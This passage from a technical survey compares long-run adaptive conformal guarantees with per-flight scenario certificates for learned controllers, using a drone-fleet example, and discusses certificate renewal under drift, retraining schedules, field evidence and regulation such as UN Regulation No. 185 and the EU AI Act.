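Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the system is "eventually safe". This means that if λ stays at or below some safe value for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than the target. Summing the updates then shows that after t steps, the average loss is at most

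ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

In the drone example, let λ set the strongest forecast wind in which the drones may fly, and suppose they stay on the ground if λ is 0 or less. With a target of 1%, a step size of 0.01, a starting value of 0.5 and K = 1, the violation frequency over 10,000 scheduled flights is at most 1.51%. But cancelled flights count as successes, so this promise can hold even if every flight that takes place is a violation. In the worst case, the first 51 flights are all violations and the fleet is then grounded. After that, λ rises above zero about once every 100 scheduled flights, and one drone takes off and strays too far again.

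Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a recorded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians from above. A simulated robot had to cross the crowd while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
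| ACI, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Decision controller, small steps | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Decision controller, large steps | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

With large enough steps, the decision controller was faster than ACI and avoided collisions. However, every planner in the table met the two-metre average, including the one that ignored people, so the guarantee cannot be the reason some of them were safe.

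An average is more useful in their second experiment, where a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and a failed grasp harms nobody. The controller adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps below 5%. In 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, it met the target and did about as well as a controller that knew the true failure probabilities.

### Learned controllers and the severity of errors

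*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) studies controllers whose only input is images. A neural network rates the safety of each action, and the system switches from its normal controller to a cautious backup if the rating is below a threshold. The method raises the threshold when the network has recently overestimated safety.

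They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method. Without any filter, the car spent an average of 287 steps per run in states that the network rated unsafe and reached 5.92 goals. A fixed threshold reduced these averages to 140 steps and 1.16 goals, and the adaptive method, with a target of 10%, reduced them to 20 steps and 0.8 goals. Both the guarantee and the step counts use the network's ratings, so they do not show how often the car hit something.

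The theorem limits errors as a share of all steps. Huriot and colleagues conclude that the same limit applies to the steps taken by the normal controller alone, but this does not follow. If the normal controller acts in half of the steps, errors could make up to twice the target share of those steps.

Standard ACI gives a near miss and a disaster the same weight. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". In their update, an error counts as 1 + b × cost, where the cost of a safety violation lies between 0 and 1 and the engineer chooses the weight b. The average of these larger errors still converges to α, so in the long run the violation frequency is at most α and the average cost is at most α/b. Because the cost is never more than 1, the same argument gives a slightly better limit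 on the average cost, α/(1 + b).

In a simulation of a car on a hill, with a target of 10% and 10,000 steps, the cost-aware method violated the constraint 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for standard ACI, and its average cost was about a fifth as high. But standard ACI with a target of 1% had fewer violations (0.9%), a lower average cost and better task performance than the cost-aware method with a target of 10%. The experiment shows that the new update makes the controller more cautious, but not that the caution is better timed.

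### When there is no safe fallback

Summing the updates gives a safety guarantee only if the controller can stop making errors once it becomes cautious enough. A predictor can always do this by including every outcome in its prediction. A machine can do it only if it has a safe action, which several of these theorems assume.

Dixit and colleagues assume that their controller always finds a plan. It often did not, and they suggest adding a backup controller. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption and propose emergency braking or hovering as the fallback. Lekeufack and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the system can become safe within K steps, but they acknowledge that only knowledge of the particular application can justify it. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) relies on the same assumption for groups of robots.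 Huriot and colleagues do not assume that their backup is safe, so their guarantee covers only the network's ratings.

Stopping is not always safe either. In the pedestrian experiment, ACI's prediction sets sometimes grew so large that the robot had nowhere to go, and people walked into it while it stood still. A drone is safe from the wind on the ground, but if a storm catches it in mid-flight, it may be unable to hover or land within its limits.

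These guarantees still restrict how the environment can change, because the fallback has to keep working. The operator would have to show separately that it will, for instance by finding the strongest wind in which a drone can land safely and showing that no flight will meet a stronger one.

### The two promises side by side

| | Certificate for the next flight | Long-run promise |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The recorded scenarios and the next one | Nothing has to be |
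| What the average covers | The winds that the next flight might meet | The flights in one deployment |
| What the operator assumes | Independent scenarios and a limit on drift | A working fallback and a known result after each flight |
| What she can use | A fixed controller or design | A controller that keeps adjusting |
| What happens after a fatal failure | The certificate had limited the chance of it in advance | No later flights can bring the average back to its target |

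The last row matters most for safety. With a 5% target, a starting value of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, ACI allows the first six flights to be violations. If the first violation destroys the only drone, the theorem still holds but doesn't help the operator. A certificate that V is at most 0.1% limits the chance of losing the drone on the next flight, although these chances add up over a long deployment.

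The long-run promise is useful because it needs no drift bound, the assumption the operator finds hardest to justify. She can also check it by counting violations. Wu and colleagues argue that in unknown and changing conditions, a guarantee of no violations is often unachievable, and that the most practical alternative is to limit how often violations happen and how much harm they do.

The argument for certificates is that the operator has to decide whether the next flight is safe enough, and she cannot tell that from a good average over past flights. A certificate is easier to justify if the change comes from a source she understands. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a safety guarantee from one episode to the next when the controller's own updates shift the distribution. Engineers can calculate a limit on that shift from how sensitively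 the system responds to the updates, but they cannot do this for the weather.

The operator can use the two promises for different purposes. If a drone leaving its altitude band only causes a short delay for other traffic, ACI is a sensible way to set the band. If straying three metres from the path could cause a crash, she needs a certificate for the controller, and should ground the fleet when she can no longer justify the drift bound that the certificate relies on.

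## How often must a learned controller be certified again?

The drone operator needs a valid certificate for the three-metre limit whenever her drones fly. Each certificate gets weaker as the wind drifts, so she has to know how soon to issue the next one.

### The renewal rule

If the window formula certifies a level ε₀ today, the ageing bound reaches the tolerance after

(ε − ε₀)/Δ flights.

With ε = 1%, β = 0.000001 and Δ = 0.000001 per flight, a record of 5,257 flights without a failure certifies a failure probability of at most 0.53%. A new certificate is therefore due after about 4,700 flights, or 4.7 days. A year requires about 78 certificates, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most about 0.00008. If the pass mark stays the same and certification of the network ends after its first failed test, that chance stays at 0.000001.

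At the best window length N, the certified level is almost exactly NΔ, so the certificate lasts ε/Δ − N flights. Here ε/Δ is 10,000 flights, or ten days. The test record covers 5.3 of those days, so the certificate lasts the remaining 4.7 days.

Trakas and colleagues started new tests every 10 to 100 control steps for a simulated robot that follows the same kind of rule. In the maze, the robot's actual risk never rose above the 30% limit. Under adaptive conformal inference, the risk exceeded that limit at some point in 99.5% of runs. But the robot had a correct bound on the drift, which the drone operator can't count on having.

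Most networks will also fail a test now and then. A low number of failures is most likely when every test has the same failure probability (another result of Hoeffding's), so the ordinary binomial formula remains valid under drift. A worked calculation for a window of 5,257 flights gives:

| Violations in the window | Certified level | Next certificate due after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53% | 4.7 days |
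| 1 | 0.58% | 4.2 days |
| 5 | 0.75% | 2.5 days |
| 12 | 0.98% | 0.2 days |
| 13 | Above 1% | No certificate |

A network that fails on one flight in 1,000 will have about five violations in the window, so it needs roughly 145 certificates a year. One that fails on one flight in 200 will have about 26 violations and can't get a certificate, even though its true violation probability V is half the tolerance.

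### When no schedule works

If the wind distribution moves by 0.1 percentage points a day, the number of flights a day determines the drift per flight, and so how long a certificate lasts:

| Flights a day | Certified level | Interval | Certificates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.05% | None | None possible |
| 500 | 0.74% | 2.6 days | 142 |
| 1,000 | 0.53% | 4.7 days | 78 |
| 2,000 | 0.37% | 6.3 days | 58 |
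| 10,000 | 0.17% | 8.3 days | 44 |

The interval can never reach ten days, and the lower rows are optimistic because flights on the same day are not independent.

The drift rate has a larger effect. At 1,000 flights a day, halving Δ lengthens the interval from 4.7 to 12.6 days, and doubling it shortens the interval to 1.3 days. If the true rate is twice what the operator assumed and she renews every 4.7 days, V could reach 1.7% before a renewal even though every test was clean.

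If Δ is above about 0.0000036, even a new certificate exceeds the 1% tolerance, so renewing more often does not help.

She could widen the margin by reserving four metres on each side of the path while still testing against three. She can then use the margin lemma to measure drift in the drone's deviations. If their distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance of half a millimetre a day, dividing that distance by the one-metre margin gives a loss of 0.05 percentage points a day instead of 0.1.

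She could also narrow the operating range. If the drones stay on the ground whenever the forecast is stormy, only the proportions of calm and breezy flights can drift. The total variation distance between summer and autumn then falls from 0.10 to 0.055, and the interval grows to nearly 11 days. This works only if the forecasts reliably identify storms. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes such changes part of certification, with repeated stages of modelling and testing that can revise the contexts in which a system may operate.

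If neither option is practical, she needs either a better drift model, such as a proven limit on the violation rate in each kind of wind, or a fallback controller whose safety does not depend on the same Δ.

### Schedules and alarms

The operator could wait for a monitor to raise an alarm instead of renewing the certificate on fixed dates. But when the evidence is unclear, the controller fails a renewal test, whereas the monitor raises no alarm.

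Suppose V is close to zero and then jumps at a random moment between two renewals. The table shows the average exposure if she checks the record only every 4.7 days and requires it to be clean. For comparison, it also shows the delay of a fresh betting test tuned to the new V, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

| V after the jump | Schedule: flights exposed | Violations | Alarm: flights exposed | Violations |
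|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 2,450 | 29 | 36,400 | 437 |
| 2% | 2,420 | 48 | 1,765 | 35 |
| 5% | 2,390 | 120 | 167 | 8 |

The schedule is far better for small increases, and the alarm for large ones. The operator can use both, and she can renew more often than every 4.7 days. Daily tests reduce the exposure after a jump to 5% to about 520 flights. If a daily test fails and she still trusts Δ, the previous certificate remains valid for another 3.7 days, which gives her time to find a replacement.

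An alarm is more serious because it may mean that the wind changed faster than Δ allows, in which case the old certificate and the old flights are no longer reliable. She needs at least 1,493 clean flights under the new conditions to certify 1% again, and she should collect more because a certificate based on only 1,493 would expire immediately. In the meantime, she can fly with the fallback controller and replay the recorded winds to test the network.

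The same choice arises in deciding when to retrain a model. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared several policies in 3,933 runs on artificial data, network traffic and loan records. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the average accuracy on the artificial data after the drift began was:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
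|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Alarm from a statistical change detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold triggered most of its retrainings in response to noise, before the drift began. The change detector often missed gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the alarms' advantage over the schedule was not statistically significant.

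The experiment favored scheduled retraining because the drift always began halfway through and about half of the scheduled retrainings came afterwards. The threshold also lacked the false-alarm guarantee of a betting test. Dasari measured accuracy, not safety violations, and left combining schedules with alarms to future work.

Delays can also upset a schedule. In the study, when retraining and installing a model took 520 steps, a schedule that called for retraining every 500 steps missed every second retraining, because each had to finish before the next could start. If the drone operator takes a day to review her test results, the certificate is already a day old when she issues it and has only 3.7 days left.

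*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses a certificate to decide whether a system may keep operating. The method checks a random sample from a window of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the average error in that window. While the bound is below the tolerance, the system makes only corrections that need few resources. If the bound rises above it, the system hands its cases to a person and may return to an earlier model or retrain. In tests on two image collections and an artificial data stream, this method almost eliminated safety violations and did better than alarms alone or scheduled retraining.

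The guarantee covers the average over the window, not the next case. If V for the drones jumped from 0 to 5%, the average over the last 1,000 flights would exceed 1% only after 200 flights, even if the operator checked every flight.

### Re-testing and retraining

A retrained network needs its own certificate, based on flights that did not influence its training. The operator can train it on flights from before the window and then test it by replaying the latest 5,257 winds. This lets her certify the network as soon as it is ready, but it will have learned nothing from the last five days.

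She could avoid this split with a method that trains and certifies on the same data. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe one that works with any training algorithm:

1. Train on a small part of the data.
2. Find the remaining scenario on which the controller does worst.
3. If the controller violates the requirement there, add that scenario to the training set and train again.
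4. Stop when the controller meets the requirement on all the remaining scenarios.

The number of scenarios in the final training set determines the bound on V, much as the number of support constraints does in a scenario program. The proof assumes independent and identically distributed data.

The counting argument for drifting scenarios extends to this method. If k of the last N flights determine the network and it passes on all the others, then with confidence 1 − β,

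V ≤ [ln(N C(N,k)/β) + ΔN(N+1)/2] / (N − k).

For the drones, the calculated level is below 1% only if k is at most three. The operator could start from a network trained on older flights, which don't count towards k, but she could add only three recent ones. The bound for identical distributions is tighter, so a better proof might allow more recent flights. For now, separate test flights are the safer choice under drift.

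She also has to avoid tuning the network to the test flights. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates the danger with 50 candidate models compared on the same 200 test cases. The best model scored 92% on those cases but only 86% on 200 others that were not used to choose it.

Flights that trigger an alarm create the same problem. Cao and colleagues suggest using them to improve the safety certificate, but point out that repeating such repairs cannot guarantee that the new certificate is valid everywhere. If the drone operator retrains on those flights, she needs different flights for the test.

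Checking that each update is better than the last is not enough either. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies AI systems that keep revising their methods of statistical analysis. In one set of experiments, every run without validation deployed a version that broke the 5% limit on false positives, and so did every run that tested only for improvement. Validating each version against the limit kept every run within it, but in one experiment it also rejected 17 valid updates.

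*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a gate that tests for improvement, but its guarantee limits the share of false improvements over many decisions, so the drone operator would need a separate bound on V for the network she deploys.

A controller that learns continuously is harder to certify. When Dasari's models updated themselves after every observation, no retraining policy did noticeably better than never retraining. Continuous updating may be a good way to keep predictions accurate, but a drone network that learned after every flight would change before any one version could build up a test record. The operator could keep flying the certified version while a copy learns, and replace it only when the copy passes its test.

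*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best retraining schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. The renewal rule includes neither cost. It gives the latest date for a new certificate, but a cheaper or more accurate network may be worth installing earlier.

### Evidence from long operation

Nobody appears to have published a measured Δ for a learned controller in service, or counted the violations between one scenario certificate and the next. The drones' drift rate is an assumption. Long-running systems provide only indirect evidence.

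Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) replayed eighteen months of data from a hotel's cooling system in *From Data to Valves*. A model that learned from every five-minute reading predicted temperatures with average errors between 0.16 and 0.45 °C, without separate retraining.

At another hotel, Ali and colleagues used a fixed model to predict daily energy use. In December 2025, the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity, and the model's bias of 7.85% exceeded the 5% limit. Retraining the model on a longer record reduced its error in total energy over a later test period from 6.05% to 1.38%. They plan to retrain it every quarter.

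These figures show how predictions can go out of date, but the study has no violation rate for the learned controller in real use. Both versions of that controller, including a newer one that learns every night, have run only in shadow mode, where their recommendations do not affect the building. In active use, the software would automatically withdraw control at a measured violation rate of 60%, which is far too high a limit for a safety certificate.

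Other trials let the controller operate a building, but they were short. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues that lasted a two-month cooling season. The learned controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a month-long test in an occupied house. Neither trial was long enough to show how performance changes over a full year.

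Evidence from robots covers many trials but not long periods of unsupervised work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that a fleet of 96 robots had a local fault every 22 minutes on average, although faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. People still judged the outcomes and reset the scenes. The paper leaves longer deployments to future work.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) simulated one version of its system with a fixed trained policy and a memory that continued to change. In one case, this version succeeded in 61% of 100 deployment trials but only 6% of the tests that followed. Freezing a network's weights is therefore not enough to keep a certificate valid if the controller also has a memory that affects its actions.

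Fleet averages can also hide failures. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a better average may conceal worse performance on one version of a robot's gripper, and recommends setting the acceptance criteria before the test. If one drone in ten had an older rotor, those drones could fail on 10% of their flights while the fleet average was still 1%. The operator would need a separate certificate for each type of rotor.

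In their emergency-braking study, Vertovec and colleagues assumed the rate of change instead of measuring it on a road. Their method collects one sample each time the car brakes, so a single car braking 100 times a day would take more than three years to supply the 119,237 samples they needed. Long-run measurements of drift and violations also seem to be missing for learned controllers in drones and power systems.

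### What regulators require

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a certificate based only on pre-deployment tests suits these systems poorly. It recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that keep the evidence valid. For the drones, the limit on Δ would be one of those assumptions.

New UN regulations for automated vehicles take a similar approach. They require manufacturers to keep audited safety management in place for the whole life of an automated driving system, and to monitor and report its performance continuously (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs identifies the text adopted in June 2026 as UN Regulation No. 185. Its record of the March session describes greater reliance on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the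 European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 44*), a certificate from an independent assessment body lasts at most five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, and at most four for other listed high-risk uses. The body can extend the certificate only after a new assessment. According to a guide by Agent Liability EU, a substantial modification to a high-risk system also triggers a new assessment, so retraining could require one before the certificate expires.

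Such a certificate confirms that a system meets legal requirements but does not bound V, so its four- or five-year term cannot replace the renewal rule. A scenario certificate at 1% would last four years after a clean test record only if the drones' wind distribution drifted by less than one percentage point in that time, about 150 times more slowly than in the example.
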